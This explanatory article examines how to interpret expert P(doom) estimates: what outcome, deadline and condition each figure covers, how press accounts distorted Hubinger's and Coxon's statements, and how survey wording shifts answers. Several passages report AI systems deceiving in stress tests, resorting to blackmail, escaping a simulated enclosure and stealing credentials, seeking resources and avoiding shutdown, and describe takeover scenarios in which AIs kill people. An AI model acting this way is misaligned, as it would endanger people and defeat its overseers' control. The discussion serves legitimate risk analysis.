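# Expert probability estimates of good outcomes from advanced AI and how to interpret them

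## What a probability of a good AI outcome states

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often put a percentage on the chance that advanced AI will turn out well or badly for humanity. One such estimate became world news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned the day before and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

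People in the field informally call the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe P(doom). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the debate about AI safety, puts his above 95%. Some of that gap is real disagreement about AI, but some may come from people answering different questions. Some mean the death of every human, others mean any permanent loss of human control, and many don't say by what date.

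### Degrees of belief and the arithmetic around them

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, a probability used as a measure of how confident he is. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can count how many of hundreds of similar past days were wet, but Hubinger has no similar cases to count. Someone with a 20% degree of belief in a catastrophe thinks it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Readers can't tell from the number alone how much evidence is behind it.

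Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and "even odds" means 50%.

Alignment, which Hubinger works on, means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A researcher who gives even odds that alignment works is assigning a 50% probability to developers achieving this. The worry is mostly about future systems, which may act in ways their makers can't follow or predict. In the same post, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans.

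Coxon instead criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for what he saw as a race towards superintelligence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Efforts to make advanced AI safe could therefore fail in two ways. Researchers may never find a technical route, meaning a method that would make advanced AI safe enough if developers carried it out properly, or they may find one but the companies and governments that matter may not carry it out in time.

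To put numbers on the pair takes a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Suppose a person gives 60% to a workable technical route existing, and 50% to its adoption if it exists. The rule is

P(route and adoption) = P(route) × P(adoption, given the route) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

She therefore gives 30% to the world getting a safe method and using it. The other 70% is not her probability of catastrophe, because it includes cases where AI stalls, AI needs less control than she fears, or people get lucky. Stating only "30% that we solve this" would also leave out her view that the institutions are a bigger problem than the science.

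A summary of many people's estimates can correctly give either the median, which is the middle estimate when they are sorted, or the mean, which is their sum divided by the number of estimates. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, mostly because of the 80% answer. Real surveys show a smaller gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

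### The outcomes people have in mind

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define, and it is the one Hubinger named. An existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. By this definition, people could live in comfort for millions of years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, if they had permanently lost nearly everything they might have become.

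In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the usual account of how this might happen. People set a goal for an AI agent, a program that acts with little supervision, and the agent takes dangerous or illegal steps to achieve it. Researchers have already seen AI systems tend to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which help with almost any goal. A far more capable system with the same tendencies might hack into power and water supplies or build biological weapons, and might kill humans to achieve its goal. It might also leave them alive, so a person's probability of takeover can be well above their probability of extinction.

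Humanity could also lose control without AI seizing it. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the newspaper that people hand over more and more power as AI automates the economy. If they could never take that power back, the result would be disempowerment, meaning humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

Disasters could also result from how people use AI. A small group could use an AI system to design a weapon, or a government could use one to make its rule permanent. Alignment does not protect against this, because a perfectly aligned system used by a tyrant does what the tyrant intends. Some people count such cases in their P(doom) because AI made them possible, and others leave them out because the AI did what its users intended.

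The better outcomes include mixed futures, in which AI cures diseases, for example, but also leaves many people poorer or less free. Futures of great flourishing are better still, with long, healthy lives and greater abundance than any society has known.

Suppose someone assigns 10% to extinction, 10% to a disempowerment that people survive, 5% to permanent rule by a small human group, 35% to a mixed future and 40% to great flourishing. She can truthfully state her P(doom) as 10%, 20% or 25%, depending on which of the first three she counts. Her probability of a good outcome is 40% if only flourishing counts, and up to 75% if "good" means better than neutral and every mixed future qualifies. Subtracting her P(doom) from 100% therefore does not reliably give her probability of a good outcome.

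Someone who assigns a high probability to disaster can still be optimistic about the other possible outcomes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

### Why nobody can count past cases

Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that the forecasts are about, so there are no past cases in which it went well or badly. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity survived, however large the dangers were. Survival up to now is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

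The argument has some value, and optimists have a version that avoids this difficulty. According to the Los Angeles Times, they point to nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug as cases in which people foresaw disaster and then governments and companies fixed the problems as they came up. That is a decent record, but whether it applies depends on whether AI will leave time for repairs, which the two sides dispute. Someone who compares advanced AI to a more capable species arriving in a habitat will find a much grimmer record in history, and no statistical test can settle which comparison is right.

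Researchers have observed current models being deceptive in stress tests and resorting to blackmail in simulated settings, as the Financial Express described in *'AI could kill all humans'*. In one experiment, a model broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials to complete its task. These results are good reasons to take loss of control seriously, but they don't yield a percentage for extinction, because they come from controlled tests designed to provoke trouble and from systems much weaker than the ones at issue. Hubinger himself described the risk from today's models as low. Estimating the risk at "more than 10% within a decade" also requires a judgement about how fast AI will advance and whether safety research will keep up.

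Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Tim Harford, who quoted him in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, compared the problem with ordinary forecasting. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for testing expert predictions, had forecasters tie each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited to see whether it came true. Harford pointed out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction. He saw more hope in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, because people can observe these disasters and they may provide some information about larger ones.

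### How the practice spread

People were arguing about superhuman AI on online forums in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky, now among the most pessimistic, at first expected it to be friendly. The term P(doom) probably dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. Tyler meant the end of the world in general. He asked why people so consistently overestimated its probability, and suspected that those who predicted doom enjoyed the attention and the heroic role.

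For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out the spread of opinion. The respondents estimated about a one-in-three chance that machines of roughly human ability would prove bad or extremely bad for humanity.

P(doom) was insiders' shorthand until 2023. That March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that impressed and alarmed many people in the field. Hinton left Google the same spring and warned that the technology was growing more dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, voiced similar fears. By the end of the year, newspapers were explaining P(doom) to their readers.

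The sceptics objected to the term "p(doom)" as well as to the numbers. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King complained that people used it for different things. Some meant the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future, and many included nuclear war and climate change. He advised defining the exact class of events instead when talking to someone who understands probability. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Taboo P(doom)*, wanted to split "doom" into at least four outcomes, to separate human extinction from futures in which people remain on Earth.

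The word caught on anyway, and by September 2026 Harford was calling it "suddenly mainstream". That autumn Collins Dictionary put it on its list of the year's words, according to KSL's *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026), and defined it in terms of the collapse of human civilization. This is yet another meaning, since many people could survive such a collapse. Oxford University Press shortlisted "doomerism", which it defines as extreme pessimism, especially the view that catastrophe is "inevitable and impossible to prevent", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Oxford's 2026 Word of the Year shortlist features 'slopaganda', 'doomerism'* (2026). The two words are easy to confuse, but a person with a P(doom) of 20% thinks catastrophe will probably not happen and may well believe that people can lower the figure further.

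Tyler's suspicion has also resurfaced. Harford listed small talk, attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions, and asked whether swapping P(doom) figures might be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI. Some cynics told the Los Angeles Times that large AI companies stress the danger because regulation would keep out new competitors. Such motives are a reason to ask what a figure is based on, but they don't show that it is too high, just as a company's interest in selling AI doesn't show that its reassurances are false.

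### Four questions to put to any figure

Sources differ in the outcome they describe. Hubinger wrote of the death of all humans, Collins refers to the collapse of civilization, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents judged whether the result would be "bad". An honest estimate will be higher for a broader outcome.

A probability estimate depends on the period it covers. If the risk of extinction is 10% each decade, it reaches 41% over fifty years (1 − 0.9⁵). Two people with identical views can therefore report 10% and 41% because one is estimating the risk over a decade and the other over fifty years.

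Many estimates are conditional on someone building very advanced AI. A person who sees a 40% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives by 2040, and a 25% chance that it arrives by then, sees only a 10% chance that both happen. Assumptions about human behaviour matter just as much, and speakers seldom state them. The same person might give a far lower probability of catastrophe if global regulation is effective than if companies race and governments don't intervene.

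One researcher's post on X and the median of a large survey are different kinds of evidence, even when both give 10%. To interpret the post, a reader needs to know what the researcher has seen and how he arrived at his number. For the survey, the reader needs to know who received the questions, how the organisers worded them, and who replied.

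## How to read a single estimate

To interpret one person's estimate, a reader needs to know the outcome, the deadline, the assumption behind it and the kind of opinion it is, preferably in that order, because comparing two people's deadlines is of little use until it is clear that they mean the same event.

1. Identify the outcome in the speaker's own words. If the speaker said only "doom", write down the narrowest and the broadest event that would fit.
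2. Turn the deadline into a date. "Within ten years", in a statement from September 2026, means by September 2036. Some deadlines run from an event instead, such as the building of powerful AI, and they give no date unless the speaker also says when to expect that event.
3. Look for an assumption. Speakers often assume that someone builds advanced AI, or that nobody intervenes to make it safer. Either assumption normally makes the probability of disaster higher than the same person's overall figure.
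4. Ask whether the speaker is reporting a personal model, meaning the answer their own reasoning gives, or a view they have adjusted because other informed people disagree.

Hinton's estimates show how much adjusting for other people's opinions can matter. The essay *On AI Doom* lists him as "personally" at 50%, although he told the BBC that 10% was reasonable. He had described a similar gap in 2024, when he said that his own view was above 50% but that he gave 10 to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Both numbers can be honest because the higher one reflects his own reasoning, while the lower one is closer to what he would bet on. Someone who averages many adjusted figures will count popular opinions several times.

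### Hubinger's statement of September 2026

Hubinger was replying to a post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced both posts.

The outcome in Hubinger's estimate is the death of every human, which excludes any takeover that people survive. Read literally, the Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives only the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it does, since the percentage already accounts for the uncertainty that "could" suggests.

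His deadline is September 2036. He stated no assumptions, so his figure presumably covers everything he thinks may happen by then, including a slowdown in AI progress, government intervention and a breakthrough in safety research. Since he called the risk from current models low, nearly all of his probability must come from much more capable systems that don't exist yet. If he thought there was a 50% chance of such systems arriving by 2036, he would have to put the chance of extinction if they arrived above 20%.

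He wrote "personally" to mark the figure as his own opinion, and the Financial Express pointed out that Anthropic had not adopted it. He wrote "we" in the sentence before, but the belief he attributed to his colleagues was only that AI could kill everyone. He didn't say whether he had adjusted his number for people who disagree. "More than 10%" is only a lower bound, so both 11% and 60% would fit it.

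### How press accounts changed it

Coxon's "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger's "within the next decade" sound alike, and many readers saw them together because Hubinger had quoted Coxon's post. Several writers then merged them. The Los Angeles Times gave Hubinger's wording correctly in the body of its article, but the summary at the top attributed the estimate to "researchers" and gave the deadline as "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an essay attacking people who take such numbers too seriously, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later turned it into a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us "by 2030".

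The change matters because, if the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance of extinction by September 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Conversely, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about a 22% chance by September 2036. Hubinger's remark about current models suggests that he'd put even less of the risk in the early years than a constant yearly risk would imply.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) drops "more than" from Hubinger's estimate in the headline and adds "without proper safeguards" in the summary. The added phrase makes the estimate conditional, so the number should change too. For example, if Hubinger thinks there is a 50% chance that safeguards will be adequate, and sees no risk if they are, an overall risk of 10% means a 20% risk without adequate safeguards. By adding the condition and keeping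 the number, Maxwell made Hubinger sound less worried than he is.

*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) changed both the speaker and the date, although its list of key points has Hubinger giving the figure "within the next decade". The French-language Canadian paper L'Express also attributed the estimate of 10% within ten years to Coxon, in an account of the September statement that had drawn the most attention. The post that made Coxon famous gave no percentage, but TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reported three days after he resigned that he, too, put the risk at 10% in ten years, if AI companies don't get things in check. L'Express may therefore not have confused the two men, but it left out the condition that distinguishes Coxon's estimate from Hubinger's.

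Coxon also gave several timeframes for other outcomes that week. According to IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He told *WIRED* that if alignment fails, a catastrophic outcome could come in the next few years. These statements are compatible if people lose control of AI first and die later or not at all. A reader who treats them as predictions of one event will think he keeps changing his mind.

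Headlines can also attribute views to people who never stated them. Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts warning that AI could kill us all "very soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but saw a number of ways AI could go poorly for humanity.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objected to giving a single number when CNN asked him for one that month. He said a percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. IBTimes' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could* reported that he put the chance of something going wrong very low on the right path and possibly even higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong one. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because he could still say how likely he thinks each path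 is, and without that nobody can tell how worried he is overall. Shendruk's table of P(doom) figures lists him at 10–25% and defines P(doom) as human extinction. But he gave that range in a 2023 interview for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which people could survive.

### From takeover to extinction

In the comments under the results of a 2026 survey of people at a summit on existential risk, a commenter asked Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He answered that he put an AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and that he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards.

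Greenblatt had set out his view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. By takeover he means that AI systems which go badly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. If that happens, he puts literal extinction at around 25%, and expects about half of the people then living to die. He got there by going through the reasons that AIs might have for killing people:

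- AIs that expand industry without limit could make Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt thinks that this causes extinction in about 15% of takeovers. He doesn't go higher because keeping humans alive would probably cost the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so that even a very slight wish to spare people might be enough. He thinks such a wish is about 85% likely to exist, but leaves a roughly 20% chance that it fails to save people, for instance because rival AIs are racing each other.
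- AIs might actively want people dead, perhaps because of something odd that they picked up in training. He gives this about a 4% chance of causing extinction.
- AIs might kill people in order to seize power or to hold on to it. If industrial expansion hasn't already wiped everyone out, he gives this a 5% chance of doing so.

Multiplying the two researchers' figures gives

P(takeover, then extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09.

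This 9% is the chance of a takeover by 2036 that wipes out humanity by some time in the 2330s, because Shlegeris's ten years apply only to the takeover, and Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within the following 300 years. The chance of extinction by 2036 must be lower, and neither man stated it, so Hubinger's "more than 10%" doesn't show that he nearly agrees with them. Shlegeris also said only that he "mostly" agreed with Greenblatt, and he may define a takeover differently. The 9% is useful for showing how much lower the chance of extinction can be than the chance of takeover, but it isn't anyone's own estimate.

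Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and people who share most of his assumptions could still dispute the 25%. One reader replied that he couldn't give more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would care about humans even a little, which would make extinction the usual result of a takeover. Replacing 25% with 85% in the same multiplication gives about 30%.

### Paul Christiano's separate figures

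Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, has done more than most to say which question each of his numbers answers. A list read out on the SSC Podcast (2023) that March had him at 10–20%, alongside seven figures for other people and groups. The next month he published a post, *My views on "doom"*, that broke the subject into separate outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the breakdown:

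| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by later AI that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other causes, such as a permanent dystopia |

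He used "powerful" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The outcomes overlap, so adding the three totals would count some futures two or three times. Any of the three could be reported as his P(doom), and the largest is more than double the smallest.

Christiano asked readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another without having learned anything in between. The difference between his 22% and his 20% is therefore too small to mean anything, but the gap between 22% and 46% is meaningful because the 46% includes many futures in which AI never takes over.

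All of these estimates allow for the efforts people will make to reduce the danger. Christiano put the probability of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15%. When a reader asked in the comments what it would be if nobody made such efforts, he raised it to about 50%, but warned that "no effort" was a vague condition.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and published a statement that gave no percentage. He saw a "meaningful risk" that rapidly advancing AI would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but it is conditional on building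 superintelligence that way. He added that "most people could die" if control is lost, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, so he again treated loss of control and mass death as separate outcomes.

Two months later, he did give a number, in lectures that appeared as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He said any number would express someone's subjective opinion.

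Christiano's 22% estimate from 2023 allowed for precautions, while his 50% estimate from 2026 is for a world that takes very few, so the two figures don't show that his estimate more than doubled. The closest match from 2023 is his answer in the comments, which was also about 50%. That comparison suggests his view of reckless development has barely changed, although the two conditions aren't quite the same.

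The time frame of Christiano's estimate has changed a great deal. In November he spoke of a high risk within three years, and Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Christiano said there that his most obvious mistake had been expecting things to move much more slowly than they did.

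Even Rob Wiblin, a sympathetic listener who introduced the lectures, did not state the condition consistently. He correctly described the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, but in the same introduction he spoke of driving it "down from 50%", as if that were the present level.

### Why one minus P(doom) is not the chance of a good outcome

Christiano's 46% estimate implies a 54% probability that humanity will not have irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of powerful AI. That 54% is an upper limit on his probability of a good outcome, provided that no future counts as both good and doomed. His probability of a good outcome may be far lower, because at least three kinds of future are neither good nor doomed.

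The probability that Hubinger's forecast for 2036 doesn't assign to extinction includes every future in which nobody builds the dangerous technology by then. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, for example, humanity will have survived past 2036 but will still face the danger.

Human tyranny is harder to classify. A commenter on the diagrams of Christiano's figures objected that "good" and "irreversibly messed up" don't cover everything, and imagined AI giving all political power to a single immortal dictator. Life would be terrible, but whether it stayed that way would depend on one person's psychology. The dictator might relent after a thousand years, and humanity might then do well for billions more. This future isn't irreversible, but the commenter didn't want to call it good, because people promised a good future would hurry towards it when they shouldn't.

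In the remaining, mediocre futures, people survive, keep control and live under tolerable governments, but end up with much less than they could have had. Someone who assigns most of their probability to these futures can have a low P(doom) and still have little hope of a great outcome.

### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-authors at the research organisation Forethought, is about mediocre futures. It separates surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if humanity survives. It measures flourishing as a share of the best that humanity could achieve.

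In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80%, and a future in which we survive is worth, on average, 10% of the best possible one. If catastrophe is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, the shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

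The numbers are an illustration and not a measurement, and the result is very sensitive to them. With S for the chance of survival and F for the share of value that survivors achieve, the ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

If F is 60% instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 36 to about 2.7. If F equals S, the two problems are the same size.

So the argument depends on F being low, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend in *No Easy Eutopia*. A future could seem wonderful to nearly everyone in it and still lose most of its possible value through one moral mistake. Its people might create huge numbers of digital minds that can suffer and treat them as tools, or use the resources beyond Earth for something worthless. Societies that thought well of themselves have kept slaves, so people could plausibly overlook a mistake that large. Losses also compound if a future's value is the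 product of several factors. Five factors at 70% each give 0.7⁵, or about 17% of the maximum.

Critics can reply that this sets the standard too high. On many ordinary views, value levels off once everyone has a long, free and happy life, and a trillion more galaxies add little. F could then be 90% in any decent future, and most of the difficulty would lie in surviving. This reply is strong, since few people outside philosophy would call a world without poverty or disease a 10% success. But it depends on a view about value that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as one possibility among several, and even on that view a hidden moral catastrophe could spoil the outcome.

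Another reply is that survivors can correct their mistakes. They would have time, wealth and very capable AI advisers, and might come to agree on what is worth doing. Even if they didn't, groups with different values could trade, so that each got most of what it cared about. *Convergence and Compromise* considers both hopes and finds more promise in trade than in agreement, but warns that a few people may hold all the power by then, or that some groups could get their way through threats. MacAskill adds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that advanced AI could let whoever is in charge lock in laws and values for a very long time, in which case the chance to correct mistakes might never come.

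Another objection is practical, and MacAskill partly grants it. People know roughly what preventing extinction involves, whereas "make the future flourish" is vague and probably harder to influence. Extinction is also the only mistake certain to leave nobody to fix it. These are good reasons to doubt that effort should follow the 36-to-1 ratio. But survival and flourishing are still different, and someone who thinks F is 90% still needs to state that estimate separately, because P(doom) doesn't include it.

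### One person's 100%, split five ways

Asking for the whole distribution avoids most of these problems, and a large survey of AI researchers has used this type of question. Suppose a forecaster divides 100% among five descriptions of the world in 2060. The right-hand column gives her probabilities assuming someone has built advanced AI by then. She gives that an 80% chance, so each figure in the column is her overall probability divided by 0.8.

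| The world in 2060 | Overall | If someone has built advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built advanced AI | 20% | – |
| AI systems have taken over | 16% | 20% |
| A small group of people rules permanently with AI's help | 8% | 10% |
| People are in control, but the future is mediocre | 36% | 45% |
| Humanity is flourishing | 20% | 25% |

Her P(doom) is 16% if she counts only takeover and 24% if she also counts permanent human rule. If she assumes that advanced AI arrives, these figures rise to 20% and 30%. Without that assumption, her P(doom) is 4% if she counts only extinction and agrees with Greenblatt that a quarter of takeovers end in it, though some of those extinctions may come after 2060.

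Subtracting the lowest and highest of these (4% and 30%) from 100% gives 96% and 70%, but her probability of flourishing is 20%, or 25% if someone builds advanced AI. The difference is mostly mediocre futures, which she may consider well worth having, and futures without advanced AI, which she has not described further.

Now suppose that governments agree to put all advanced AI under a single agency. She thinks this would halve the chance of an AI takeover, from 16% to 8%. But she also thinks the agency's leaders might never give up their power, so she doubles her probability of permanent rule by a small group, from 8% to 16%. If her P(doom) covers only takeover, it has fallen by half, even though her probability of flourishing is still 20%.

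## How to ask for a probability

Most people work out probabilities like those in the table only when someone asks, so the wording of the question and the form of the answer affect the result. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the procedure of getting a probability from a person or group.

Words alone are a poor substitute for a number. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman gives the example of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who in 1961 privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

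A probability can still look firmer than the opinion behind it. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) starts from a finding, at least 75 years old, that about 25% of people give a different answer when researchers ask them the same question twice, even if nothing relevant has changed. AI specialists who have thought about the subject for years probably give more consistent answers, but a shift of a few percentage points between two rounds of a survey is still weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

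### Percentages and "1 in X"

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2023, describes a forecasting tournament and an accompanying survey of 912 college graduates from the general public. When the graduates answered in percent, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

FRI then ran a follow-up survey on the same sample with another answer format. Participants first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the second is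 600,000 times lower than 2%.

Neither set of answers is a reliable measure of what the public believes. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is already a large risk of extinction. The list of examples may have led people to give lower answers, because someone who has just read about lightning and presidents will be thinking of odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its test can't separate the two effects. Separating them would take four groups, testing each format with and without the examples.

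The test also covered only the public. One FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and the superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy on short-run questions) are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of 100 rather than 750,000, an estimate of 3% would still fall to 0.03%.

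Answers given as percentages look fairly consistent. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports an online survey of 395 people in the United States, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. If the yearly risk were constant, 5% in a century would imply about 2.5% in 50 years and 23% in 500, so people took the deadline into account quite sensibly. Their 5% for a century is also close to what FRI's respondents said about 2100. The two surveys could agree because both used percentages, even if the figure is far from right.

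An elicitor can easily help respondents check their answers by restating each one as a frequency and offering a chance to change it. If someone types 5%, a plain "that is 1 in 20" is best, because a careless comparison to something like dice rolls can confuse them.

 Someone who has answered 1 in 15 million should likewise see "that is 0.0000067%".

### Bins, totals and lists

Letting respondents write in any number allows them to state their exact estimate, but answers bunch at round figures, and some people write 50% to mean they have no idea. Bins, such as "under 1%", "1–5%" and "5–20%", are easier for respondents but lose detail, since "under 1%" covers both 0.9% and one in a billion. Respondents also tend to read the options as a hint about what is normal, so 10% looks alarming if the top bin is "above 5%" and mild if the bottom bin is "0–20%".

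Some elicitors ask people to divide 100% among several outcomes. This prevents answers that add up to more than 100%, but the estimates then depend on how the elicitor divides the outcomes. People tend to start from an even split and adjust too little, so they usually give "catastrophe" a higher probability when it is one of two options than when it is one of five.

A group's median answers may also not add up to 100%, even when each expert's answers do. Suppose three experts divide 100% among outcomes A, B and C, and each puts 80% on a different outcome and 10% on each of the others. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, while the means are 33⅓% each and add up to 100%. For this reason, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports means for such questions, although it uses medians elsewhere. The panel, an FRI project known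 as LEAP, sends monthly forecasting questions about AI to 339 experts, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public.

Background information can influence answers too. LEAP's organisers told panelists that generative AI was assisting about 2% of US work hours, and asked what the share would be in 2030. The median expert forecast was 18%. A later version of the study behind the 2% figure implied 4.1%, and it is not known whether that higher baseline would have changed the forecast.

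An open question avoids hints by letting people name the risks themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such risks, asked Americans and Dutch people for the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation that polls the public, reports that about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. It points out that an open question picks up what is already on people's minds and stops them from choosing a risk they had never heard of. But the 7% measures how many people thought of AI unprompted, not how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and many of the other 93% might call AI dangerous if asked about it.

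When you split "AI causes a catastrophe" into takeover, engineered pandemics, war and permanent dictatorship, and ask people for the probability of each, the answers often add up to more than the probability they give for catastrophe as a whole. Each item reminds them of a possibility they had overlooked, or makes that possibility so vivid that they overestimate it. The total may be better or worse than the answer to a single broad question, but the two aren't directly comparable.

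Small changes in the description of an outcome can affect estimates as much as the question's format does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, compares two medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap makes sense, because automating labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

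### Conditional questions

A conditional question lets everyone answer under the same assumption. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organisers asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded AI development". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median in the second survey was 70%.

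This 70% is higher than the 5% median among AI researchers both because of that condition and because the respondents had chosen to attend an event about a very pessimistic book.

Conditional questions can also show where experts disagree. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts forecasting AI's economic effects disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. If researchers had asked only for an overall forecast, they could not have told these two disagreements apart.

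Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more questions about how forecasts differ under different policies, because a decision-maker who hears only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. This is good advice, but it has one pitfall.

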